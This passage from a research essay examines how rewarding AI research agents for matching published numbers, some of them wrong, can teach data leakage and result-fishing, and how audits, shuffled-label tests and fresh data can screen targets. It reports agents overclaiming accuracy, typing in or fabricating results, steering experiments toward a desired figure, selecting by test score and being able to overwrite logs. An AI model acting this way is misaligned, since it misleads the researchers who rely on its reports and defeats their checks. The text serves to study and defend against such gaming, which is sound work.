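The harm also depends on whether the model can produce the wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model sometimes produces it and inactive if it never does. With an inactive label, every attempt is marked wrong, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Inactive labels still lower test scores. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 800 maths problems averaged 44.5% across six tests when one label in ten was inactive, but 36.1% when half were. With an active label, some attempts earn a reward, and training makes the wrong answer more likely.

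A typing error that turns 81% into 18% is practically inactive, because an agent could match it only by wrecking the classifier. A leak is active, because agents can reproduce it by making the same mistake as the authors. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the wrong answers came from an untrained copy of the model they then trained. The model earned a 149% higher average reward with these answers than with correct ones, because it already tended to give them.

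Errors that inflate scores do further damage because the methods that reproduce them also work on other papers. If published errors were random, much of what an agent learned from matching one would not help it match the next. But leaving duplicates in the data, or choosing the best of ten seeds by test score, raises the score on almost any task. An agent that has learned such a method can also use it later, when it reports on its own experiments and has no published value to match. An agent could also learn to match a number that is too low, for instance by cutting training short, but it would have little reason to do that in its own research.

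The 90% of targets that are right also do little to offset the effect of the other 10%. In maths, training on a problem with a correct key penalises bad reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues argue that these problems move the model towards right answers even on problems with wrong keys, which helps to explain why accuracy improved about equally on both kinds early in training. When an agent can see the published value, a right target penalises searching for a way to match it much less, because the search also produces the right number.

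### What agents do with no number to match

Training can only strengthen a mistake that an agent makes at least occasionally. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) directly measured one such mistake in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*. They gave four Claude models daily data on financial instruments, with names and dates hidden, and asked them to predict returns over roughly the next month. They compared the score each agent claimed, based on its own validation, with its score on later data it had not seen.

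In 39 of the 162 valid runs that reported a validation score, the agent claimed a correlation more than 0.2 above the real one, when typical real correlations were between 0.10 and 0.13. Most of this overclaiming came from how the agents chose their validation data. In 26 of the 28 runs that held out random days, the agent overclaimed by more than 0.2, because returns on neighbouring days cover largely the same period, as in the emergency arrivals forecast. In the 115 runs that kept the days in order, the claimed correlation was typically almost identical to the later score.

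On seven of the ten prompts, Sonnet 5.5 held out random days in 18 of 35 runs, Opus 5.5 in five and Fable 5.1 in none. Some Opus and Fable agents noticed the leak themselves and chose a split that avoided it. When the prompt called for a sound method with a gap between the periods, no run overclaimed by more than 0.05.

Nobody had rewarded these agents for matching a published value, and nothing suggests they were trying to mislead anyone. But suppose a published paper had made the same mistake and its score became a target. In a group of eight attempts, Sonnet would hold out random days about four times. Only those attempts could match the paper, so training would favour them. For Fable, the target would have no effect at first, unless Fable saw the number and started searching for a way to match it. A match reward may therefore do the most damage to agents that are already somewhat careless.

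This also limits a remedy proposed by Yang and colleagues. Their program replaces a suspect label with the model's most common answer if that answer stays the same and becomes more frequent during training. With half of the labels inactive, it brought the average score back from 36.1% to 44.9%. Applied to published values, it would replace a published 94% with 81% when most attempts agree on 81%. That works only while most attempts evaluate correctly, and about half of Sonnet's attempts did not.

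Agents also sometimes skip the experiment. Kohler and colleagues had a language model inspect the scripts from 335 runs for results that were typed in instead of calculated from the data. It rated 293 runs as clean and 42 (13%) as suspect to some degree. The suspect runs had lower grades on average, 2.55 against 3.03 on a scale where 5 is an A, so typing in numbers did not seem to help. This is to be expected, because the agents were not given the published results and could only invent or remember them.

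In early versions of the system, agents could see the results and often copied them. Kohler and colleagues gave later agents empty tables to fill in, both to prevent this and to stop agents from rerunning their code until the numbers matched. People had checked the papers in this study, but only to confirm that the papers' code gave the published results.

### Whether reproducing the flaw is harmless

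A developer could object that an agent asked to reproduce a paper should reproduce its flaws too. If the published method splits scans at random, an agent that does the same and gets 94% has done what it was told. It would be odd to penalise that, and odder to reward an agent for running a different experiment without saying so. Reproducing flawed results is also useful. Kapoor and Narayanan could measure the effect of the leaks in the civil war papers only because they could compare the original results with corrected ones. An agent that reports "94% with the published method, 81% after removing duplicates" has done better work than one that reports either number alone.

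This is a good defence of the second way of working, but not of the third. When the paper doesn't mention the mistake, the agent can't reproduce it by following the described method. It finds the leak by trial and error, and its explanation for choosing that split will probably be made up afterwards.

Even for the second way, the defence depends on whether the reward takes the report into account. A match reward gives 1 to an agent that gets 94% whether or not it explains the duplicates, so the agent has no incentive to keep explaining them. If the agent has a time limit, the second evaluation also leaves less time for matching the number. An agent that starts out mentioning such flaws may gradually stop. If it submits 81% as its main result and gives 94% in a note, it gets no reward.

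A reward can also depend on the explanation in an agent's report, but a person or an automated grader must judge whether the explanation is true. Otherwise agents could earn the extra reward by attaching the same vague warning to every result.

### Training an agent on figures from 100 papers

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant attempt so far, uses such a reward to train an agent called Faraday to recreate figures from published papers. The researchers built 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. They trained Faraday on 242 machine learning tasks and tested it on 68 tasks from AI applied to science. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and has one hour on a seventh of a graphics processor to run the experiment and draw the figure. Most of the original experiments are too large for that, so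 it often has to design a smaller version. Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model that plans the work and leaves the programming to GPT-5.5, a much larger model.

The reward comes from another AI agent acting as a judge. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 first writes a scoring guide without seeing the original figure, to keep the guide from fixating on exact values. The judge, which does see the figure, then has ten minutes to examine the agent's code, transcript, write-up and result, and can rerun the code. It gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of five points, and the reward is their average:

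1. how closely the new figure resembles the original
2. how well the result supports the paper's claim
3. whether the experiment carries out what the paper describes
4. how well the agent used its time and computing
5. whether it followed the rules and did not cheat

By this judge's scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Its average score on the test tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Human experts compared the three agents in 41 cases where the judge had put Faraday well ahead, and agreed with the judge in 29. On ten tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, the judge's rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with human experts' rankings. The correlation among the experts themselves was also low, at 0.30.

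Faraday did better than Claude on depth of experiments, support for the paper's claim and resemblance to the figure. The last two of these reward agreement with the paper. Faraday and Claude were about equal on following the paper's method and on integrity. This doesn't show that training neglected integrity, because the model Faraday started from may have been worse at it.

One task shows the difference between experimenting and searching for a desired result. Faraday and GPT-5.5 each had to train an early neural network to learn a regular rhythm, and both failed at first. When Faraday's programming assistant tried to set the network's values by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, chose starting values and added training goals that steered the network towards the rhythm, then picked a saved version that showed the desired result.

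The task instructions forbid agents to fabricate the figure or to work out its data from the rest of the paper. An agent may check its figure against the paper and improve it, as long as real experiments produce the result. A separate prompt has stricter rules. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote it for the GPT-5.5 baseline over 24 rounds, after reading the baseline's attempts and the judge's comments. That prompt bans fitting to reported values and choosing seeds, splits or stopping points after seeing the results. It also includes the line "An honest miss scores far better than a manufactured match." Presumably Claude included these bans because it had seen such attempts lose points.

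The same prompt tells the agent that if two methods give similar results where the paper shows a difference, the set-up is wrong and needs fixing. That is good advice if the paper is right, but if the paper is wrong, an agent that follows it will keep changing the experiment until the difference appears.

Falck and colleagues inspected every task by hand, but they checked only that the figure was properly hidden, showed results and had the right caption, not whether the published results were correct. Despite this inspection, they had to fix the captions of 17% of the tasks shortly before the end of training. They write that some results will inevitably fail to replicate, and that choosing highly regarded papers has mostly protected them so far. They estimate that three large conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year. Before expanding the pool, they say, they would need judges that recognise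 results that don't replicate, and agents that test for this and report it honestly.

This reward penalises an honest mismatch less than a reward for matching the published figure would. Suppose the figure is wrong. An agent that evaluates correctly might get 0.5 on each of the first two criteria and full marks on the rest, for a reward of 0.8. An agent that reproduces the error gets 1.0 if the judge misses it, and 0.7 if the judge takes off half a point for method and a full point for integrity. So the reward favours the correct evaluation only if the judge usually spots the error. An agent could also lose points on the third criterion for correcting a flaw that the paper describes as part of its method.

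The published scoring guides show a similar bias. They give credit for admitting that a result differs from the paper's, but one of them gives full marks for a different result only when the experiment's smaller scale explains the difference, with no provision for cases where the paper is wrong.

One experiment in the paper comes close to testing wrong targets, though it was designed to see whether Faraday could handle new problems. Falck and colleagues had Claude rewrite ten papers so that each made a different claim, usually the opposite of the original. For example, the paper on the training method Adam shows that one of Adam's correction steps matters, but the rewritten version claims that the step is unnecessary. If the original findings are right, most of these rewritten claims are false. Claude also made ten versions that kept the original claim but used different data. Faraday scored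 higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 tasks.

Falck and colleagues present this as weak evidence that Faraday can innovate, and note that they never validated the judge on such tasks. What Faraday's figures showed on the ten rewritten claims matters more here. If they showed the real effect and the write-up said so, the training had encouraged honest reporting, but if they showed the invented effect, it had taught Faraday to produce whatever the paper claims. The paper doesn't report which happened, but anyone with the saved runs could find out.

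### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies trained an agent with a match reward on numbers known to be wrong and then examined how it worked on other tasks. The noise studies used maths, programming and database queries, where the model gives an answer and has no evaluation to tamper with. Bencsik and colleagues measured leaks in agents they had not trained, and Falck and colleagues trained an agent without knowing which of its targets were wrong. Each step in the argument that a match reward would make agents leak more is plausible, but none of these studies tested the whole argument.

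Researchers could run a direct test without a large collection of discredited papers. They could start with a few hundred sound results and replace 10% of them with the scores that the same methods get when test data leak into training. They would train one copy of an agent on this pool and a second on the original results. A third copy would train on results in which the same 10% were changed by equally large amounts, but in random directions, to separate the effect of leaks from that of noise.

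All three copies would then work on new datasets with no number to match, and the researchers would compare the accuracy each copy reports with its accuracy on unseen data. If the first copy overstates its accuracy more than the third, leaky targets teach something that random errors don't. Running the whole experiment twice, first with the published values visible and then with them hidden, would show how much of the effect comes from searching for the number.

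## Choosing and grading the numbers an agent must reproduce

Nobody has run that experiment, so a developer who trains on published values should assume that the wrong ones do some harm. The developer can limit it by screening the targets before training and deciding what to do with those that fail. The reward can also depend on how the agent got its result, as well as the result itself.

### Why working code is not enough

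A common way to choose papers is to keep those whose code runs. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) started with 5,090 packages of code and data on the website CodeOcean and kept 90 papers that met ten criteria. The code had to finish within 45 minutes, start with a fairly simple command, give nearly the same result every time, and reproduce its results on the team's machines. The other criteria covered matters such as subject, programming language and file size, and none of the ten required the evaluation to be sound.

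Siegel and colleagues say they wanted to test whether agents can reproduce the output of a paper's code, not whether the paper's results are correct, so they saw no need to include irreproducible papers. They ran each package three times by hand and used the output as the answer key. That is a sensible way to test whether agents can run code, but if a bug makes the output wrong, the answer key is wrong too. For example, the hospital's script that skips 20 crashed scans and prints 95% could pass all ten criteria.

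Keeping only papers whose code runs may leave the share of wrong targets unchanged. Suppose 1,000 papers each report one value, 150 of the values are wrong, and the code runs for 40% of papers whether their values are right or wrong. The filter keeps 400 papers, 60 of them with wrong values, which is still 15%. The share would fall if authors who release working code also evaluate more carefully. But all 12 civil war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan examined came with code and data, and four had serious errors. The filter is still a useful first step, because the most informative checks need code that runs.

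### Inspecting the code and the data

The auditor first writes down the claim that the score is meant to support. They then read the code from the line that loads the data to the line that prints the score, noting every place where it uses test data. They also run the scoring code on made-up predictions whose correct score is known.

It is best to search for duplicates, shared patients and missing data sources once per dataset instead of once per paper, because papers in a large pool of targets use many of the same benchmarks. If 60 papers use one collection of brain scans with the same split, a single search covers all 60. A paper that makes its own split needs its own search.

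### Rerunning with shuffled labels

Suppose half of the hospital's scans show a tumour. The auditor randomly reassigns the diagnoses and reruns the whole program, from the raw data to the printed score. Nothing in a scan can now predict its diagnosis, so the accuracy should be about 50%. If the program prints 70%, either the shuffled test diagnoses are leaking to the model or the scoring code inflates the accuracy. With 200 test scans, chance typically moves a single result by about 3.5 points, so the auditor should average the results of perhaps 20 shuffles.

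If the auditor gives every scan its own random label, two copies of a scan have different labels half the time, so memorising one doesn't help with the other and the test doesn't detect the duplicates. Giving all copies of a scan, or all scans of a patient, the same random label fixes this. In the earlier example of a classifier with a published accuracy of 94%, 70% of the test scans had a copy in the training set. If the classifier memorised every copy, it would score 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 85%, when copies share a label, but 50% when they are labelled separately, the same as if there were no duplicates.

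| Fault | Every scan gets its own random label | All scans of a patient share one |
|---|---|---|
| The program chooses features on all the data | Catches it | Catches it |
| The program adds synthetic cases before the split | Catches it | Catches it |
| The scoring code accepts either of two guesses | Catches it | Catches it |
| The training set contains copies of test scans | Misses it | Catches it |
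| The same patients are in both sets | Misses it | Catches it |
| An input reveals the answer | Misses it | Misses it |
| The developers chose the best version by hand | Misses it | Misses it |

Shuffling the labels doesn't detect inputs that reveal the answer, because it also breaks the link between those inputs and the answer. A drug that doctors prescribe only after finding a tumour no longer matches the tumour label, so the model's accuracy falls to 50%. Shuffling detects selection by test score only if the program itself does the selecting. A program that picks the best of 20 independent candidates on 200 test scans will average about 57% on shuffled labels instead of 50%.

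The test also has to start from the raw data. In the civil war files, a program had already filled in the missing values using the real outcomes. Shuffling the outcomes afterwards would separate them from the filled-in values, so the score would fall to chance and the leak would stay hidden.

Even when a random-label test detects a leak, it doesn't measure how much the leak inflates the score. A model trained on random labels can learn only the leak, but with real labels it may rely on the leak much less.

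The same idea can test an agent's own conclusions. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each dataset 100 times unaltered and 100 times with every column shuffled. For five datasets, it clearly said yes to the real data and answered differently on the shuffled data. For a sixth, on California schools, its answers on the real data averaged 55.8, a weak yes, but they overlapped too much with its answers on the shuffled data to be trusted. The researchers point out that an agent can pass this test and still reach a stable but biased conclusion. This could happen if the agent made the same mistake in every analysis of the real data.

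A milder version keeps most of the real signal. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in artificial test data, so that no sound method could be expected to beat 80% or 70% accuracy. They then gave the data to Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research projects from the idea to the finished paper. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the data with a sample or with data it made up, rather than looking at the test labels, and its papers didn't always mention the replacement. Comparing the scores with the 80% or 70% limit was enough to show that they could not be right, but finding out why required the code.

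### Rerunning with a corrected split

The last check estimates what the score would have been with a correct evaluation. The auditor keeps the method and settings and corrects only the evaluation, for example by keeping each patient's data in one set, splitting by date, or moving feature selection inside the cross-validation. If the training and test sets share cases, the auditor should remove them from the training set so that the old and new scores cover the same test cases.

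Some corrections change the test cases, so chance alone can produce a gap between the original and corrected scores. With a true accuracy of 80% and two separate test sets of 1,000 cases, the scores typically differ by about 1.8 points even if nothing is wrong. A two-point drop in a single rerun is therefore weak evidence of an error. Repeating both versions over many splits would give stronger evidence, but may be impractical for methods that take days to train.

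If a run crashes or gives a different number, the auditor should record the target as unchecked, not as wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* reports that 85 of 133 checks did not succeed. In 68 of those 85, the agent saw no reason to ask the audited papers' authors for anything. They had often declared the obstacle in advance, such as private data or a very long training run. Three of the 48 successful checks still called for a clarification or a repair.

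### How well AI auditors find errors

Screening a thousand papers by hand would take years of expert time, so most developers will use AI auditors. Luo and colleagues measured how often such auditors miss flaws and raise false alarms. For each of four flaws, they collected 200 projects from the two research systems, half of them with the flaw. An auditor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, judged each project first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

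| Flaw | Found from the paper alone | False alarms | Found with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Reporting the best of several test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Overall accuracy was 51% from the paper alone, about chance, and 74% with the logs and code. Current models would probably do better on both. But the logs and code should still give an advantage, because no model can recover information that the paper omits. The researchers planted many of the flaws by editing code and logs, because the systems rarely misused metrics or leaked data on their own. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

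Selection by test score did occur naturally. Both systems try several experiments and use a language model to choose which to pursue or report, and that model has access to the test results. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 82% of the time before the change and 31.5% of the time afterwards. It chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results, which now had the best test score, in 49% of trials, up from none. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but by less. A reader of the finished paper would see only the chosen experiment.

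In a much larger study, *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 7,553 complaints about reproducing 1,149 machine learning papers, which users had posted on the papers' code pages. Agents read each paper and its code, without running anything, and listed the problems they expected. On papers from the 2026 ICLR conference, the best agent's first ten findings matched 25% of the complaints exactly and 58% at least roughly. For 90% of the papers, it came close to at least one complaint. This cost about $1.26 per paper. GPT-5.5 powered this agent and also judged whether the findings matched, so the model was partly grading its own output.

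The reported false alarm rates, between 1.4% and 3.5%, cover only problems that the authors had already fixed. Li and colleagues took 150 such problems and checked whether an agent still reported them in the repaired code. They did not measure how often an agent finds fault with a sound evaluation. Users also complain mainly about problems that get in their way. If a leak is in both the code and the published score, the user gets the expected number and has no reason to complain.

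In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 AI systems caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. If the systems had missed errors independently, together they would have missed practically none, so some errors are hard for all of them. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure. This is worrying for a screen because selection on the test set is usually an omission too.

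Litvak did not measure false alarms either. The best system made 512 comments, 71 of which matched a planted error. Nobody checked whether the other 441 were mistakes by the system or real faults already in the papers. The sample was also small, with ten papers from one field, and Litvak checked only some of the automatic matches by hand.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* reports that all six language models given the rescue-drone gesture study concluded that its training and test sets were not independent. This is weak evidence that the models can detect leakage, because the prompt asked them whether the results were free of it. The test also included no sound paper for comparison, so a model that suspected leakage in every paper would have done just as well.

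Judging how well a paper reproduces is even harder. In REPRO-Bench, agents rate the reproducibility of social science papers from 1 to 4. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) explains that the benchmark deliberately includes papers that reproduce badly, which CORE-Bench tends to exclude because of where it gets its papers. *PaperRepro* (2026) reports that its system correctly rated 51% of the 112 papers in a cleaned-up version of REPRO-Bench, but only 33% of the hardest group.

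### How many wrong targets get through

Suppose 15% of a pool of 1,000 targets are wrong, and a screen removes 70% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It removes 105 of the 150 wrong targets, leaving 45, and keeps about 808 of the 850 right ones. Of the roughly 853 targets that remain, about 5% are wrong.

The table compares this with the rates that Luo and colleagues measured, on the assumption that they would also hold for published papers.

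| Screen | Right targets kept | Wrong targets kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 150 | 15% |
| Paper alone | 473 | 80 | 14% |
| Paper, logs and code | 595 | 33 | 5% |
| 70% caught, 5% false alarms | 808 | 45 | 5% |

Reading only the papers would discard almost half of the pool for practically no benefit. Reading the logs and code as well lowers the share to 5% but also discards 255 sound targets. That loss matters less to a developer with 36,000 possible tasks than to one with 300.

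The result also depends on the starting share. With the same 70% and 5%, a pool that starts with 8% wrong targets ends with about 3%, and one that starts with 29% ends with about 11%. The wrong targets that survive are the ones with well-hidden errors, which a grader based on a similar model will probably miss too.

Developers can measure their own screen by taking 200 papers that experts have checked, planting an error in half, and counting the errors it misses and the sound papers it rejects. If the screen catches 70 of the 100 planted errors, its true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. If it rejects 5 of the 100 sound papers, its true rate of wrong rejections is probably between 2% and 11%. The planted errors shouldn't be too easy to catch. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them.

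### What to do with a flawed target

The simplest option is to drop the incorrect target. This takes no further work, and it is the only choice when nobody can calculate a correct value, as with the fingerprint datasets that had no real blood types. It is also the best choice when the corrected value is itself doubtful. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* dropped many tasks when it revised CORE-Bench. In the 45 tasks of the hardest version, it found 15 errors, including wrong answer keys and unsolvable tasks, and 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file. The revised benchmark has 39 tasks, only 29 of them from the original. Most of these faults were found only when agents became good enough to run into them, so a developer should expect to keep removing targets during training.

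Dropping flawed targets leaves fewer tasks, and an agent that trains only on sound papers gets no practice at noticing unsound ones.

Another option is to replace the published value with a corrected one, so that an agent reading a paper that reports 94% earns the reward for getting 81%. This directly rewards correct evaluation and penalises agents that steer towards the published number. The corrected value must come from the paper's own method, and someone other than the first auditor should recompute it, because a mistake in the correction would create a new wrong target.

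The replacement also needs a sensible tolerance. CORE-Bench accepts any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall:

average of the runs ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier that grows when n is small. With three runs, t is 4.30, so the interval extends about five standard deviations on either side of the mean. If s is 0.5 points, the grader accepts anything within 2.5 points. With ten runs, t is 2.26 and the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points. Three runs were enough for CORE-Bench because only 17 of its 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For a score that does vary, an interval based on three runs could include both the correct value and a published value that is two points too high.

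The developer can also keep the published value and make the flawed procedure part of the task. The instructions might tell the agent to merge the collections, split the scans at random without removing copies, report the accuracy, and explain whether it estimates the accuracy on new scans. The published 94% is then the right answer to that task, and the agent doesn't need to search for a hidden leak. This suits flaws that an auditor fully understands, and it lets an agent practise measuring the effect of an error.

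It works only if the reward depends on the agent's explanation. The developer knows which flaw each of these papers has, so a grader can compare the explanation with the auditor's record instead of judging how convincing it sounds. That matters because language models are easy to sway. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* mentions a test in which rewriting the authors' checklist answers led an AI reviewer to rate their unchanged papers more favourably.

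The pool must also contain sound papers, and agents must be asked the same question about them. Otherwise agents will learn to report a flaw every time. If 15% of the papers are flawed, an agent that never reports a flaw is right 85% of the time. Giving flawed and sound papers equal total weight in this part of the reward removes that advantage, because an agent that always gives the same answer then gets half of the available reward.

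Most developers should drop flawed numbers by default, because this requires the least trust in the audit. Corrected values are worth the effort when an experiment is small enough for an auditor to rerun many times. A few dozen well-understood flaws are probably enough to start training an agent to report them.

### Grading the run as well as the number

Screening can't stop an agent from copying the number out of the paper, or from searching for it when the target is right. RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues' benchmark of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, addresses copying by grading the evidence behind each result. Before any agent starts, the team sets each paper's target and margin, using the experiment that needs the least computation but still supports the paper's main claim. The agent gets the paper, any released code and data, the target value, and a limit on computing time.

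Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audits the run. It treats the agent's report as unproven, traces every number to the command that produced it, and compares the experiment with the one in the paper. It can recompute a score from saved predictions but does not repeat the run. It gives a grade from 0 to 10.

| Score | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 8–10 | Ran the right experiment and landed within the margin, with minor caveats at most |
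| 6–7 | Ran a real experiment but missed the margin, or departed from the paper's procedure |
| 2–5 | Made an honest attempt that failed, stopped early or ended far from the target |
| 1 | Left no evidence that anything ran |
| 0 | Broke the rules, for example by copying the number from the paper or typing it into the code |

An ordinary program enforces the harshest penalties, so the auditor can't override them. If the auditor reports a serious violation, the score becomes zero, whatever else the auditor wrote. If the auditor gives a score of 6 or more but also says it could not confirm that the code ran, the score drops to 1. Of the 396 runs that started, 53 had a serious violation.

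Three people also graded the runs, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's judgments of whether a run had reproduced the result matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82. The auditor accepted 73 runs. If the people had also accepted 73, about 60 runs would have been accepted by both. That is good enough to compare agents, but in training, an agent could learn to produce runs that the auditor wrongly accepts. Because only one person graded each run, it is also unclear how often people would disagree with each other.

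The audit was much more reliable than the agents' own reports. The agents claimed 128 successes, and one model claimed 43 when the auditor confirmed only 10. The best agent for each group of papers reproduced 41% of those that came with code, data and trained models, 27% of those where it had to train the model itself, and 15% of those without code. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money, so the strongest current agents would probably do better. A run cost about $12 on average, including computing.

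The rubric also gives an honest miss more credit than a match reward does. With the wrong target of 94%, an agent that removes the copies and gets 81% might score 6 instead of 0. But an agent that follows the paper's flawed split could score 9 or 10, so the rubric still favours the flawed evaluation. The gap could be wider, because the auditor compares the agent's split with the paper's, and correcting the split departs from the procedure.

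Tracing a number to a real run does not show that the evaluation was valid. The agent that follows the flawed split has complete logs, and the auditor can recompute the 94% exactly from its saved predictions. But the auditor won't discover that 70% of the test scans have a copy in the training set unless somebody looks for copies. In 58 of the 73 confirmed reproductions, the agent ran the authors' own main program, so any mistake in that program would have been part of the successful result.

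In 76 of Salunkhe and colleagues' runs, slightly more than the number of confirmed successes, the agent followed the paper faithfully but its result fell outside the allowed margin. The team acknowledges that without a reproduction by people, it can't tell whether the agent, chance or the paper was at fault. Developers could use such runs as a second screen for faulty targets. If several careful agents miss a target but agree on another value, an expert should check the target before training continues.

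Good records are of little use if the agent sets its own standard. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, let an agent mark a result as matched only when it had saved the output, a record of the run, the link to the code and settings, and a comparison with the paper. Over 12 runs on four papers, the agent matched all 158 of its targets. But the agent itself had chosen the targets and the rules for accepting a match, and both varied between runs on the same paper. RECLAIM avoids this by fixing its targets and margins in advance.

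A grader also has to compare the scoring code with the task's definition of the metric, because passing software tests is not enough. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to programs that contradict the written instructions but pass all existing tests. In one example, a program scores answers by similarity of meaning instead of by exact match.

None of these systems fully deals with an agent that runs many real experiments until one lands on the target. Such searching would be pointless if the agent had to record its split, seed and metric before seeing any test score, and the grader counted only the first complete run after that. The agent could repeat crashed runs with the same settings. If it later found a bug, it could fix it and report both numbers, and the grader would decide whether the fix was justified without being told which result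 was closer to the target. This requires logs that the agent can't edit. In RECLAIM, the agent could overwrite its own log files, and the team had no automatic check for this.

### Testing on fresh data

The strongest check is to score the agent's model on cases that neither the agent nor the paper's authors have had. The agent submits a classifier and the accuracy it predicts for new scans, and the grader runs the classifier on scans the hospital takes the following year. Copies, shared patients, leaky preprocessing and lucky selection can't inflate that score. Inputs that reveal the answer can't inflate it either if the new scans include only the information doctors have before a diagnosis.

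This also allows a reward that doesn't need the published value. The grader can compare the agent's predicted accuracy with the accuracy on the fresh scans. An agent that left the copies in and predicted 94% is 13 points off, while one that predicted 81% is about right. Part of the reward must still depend on how good the classifier is, or an agent could earn the full reward by building a useless one and correctly predicting its low accuracy.

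The main drawback is the work of collecting and labelling new cases. With 200 new scans, chance typically moves the score by about 2.8 points, so a gap of 13 points is obvious. To detect an inflation of two points reliably, the grader needs about 3,000 scans. If an expert takes five minutes to label each one, that is 250 hours, although the same dataset can be used to check every paper that makes the same claim about the same kind of scan. Forecasting takes less work, because the grader can wait for the answers.

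Fresh cases can also be harder or easier than the old ones, as the new ImageNet test sets showed, so a lower score does not prove that the published value was inflated. Testing several methods whose original evaluations were sound on the same fresh cases helps to show whether harder cases or an inflated value caused the drop. If those methods all lose three points and one paper's method loses 13, the extra ten points still need an explanation.

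An easier substitute is to hold back part of the existing test set when building the task. The held-back cases expose an agent that tuned its result to the cases it could see. But they come from the same collection, so they share its duplicates, its patients and any clues to where each image came from.
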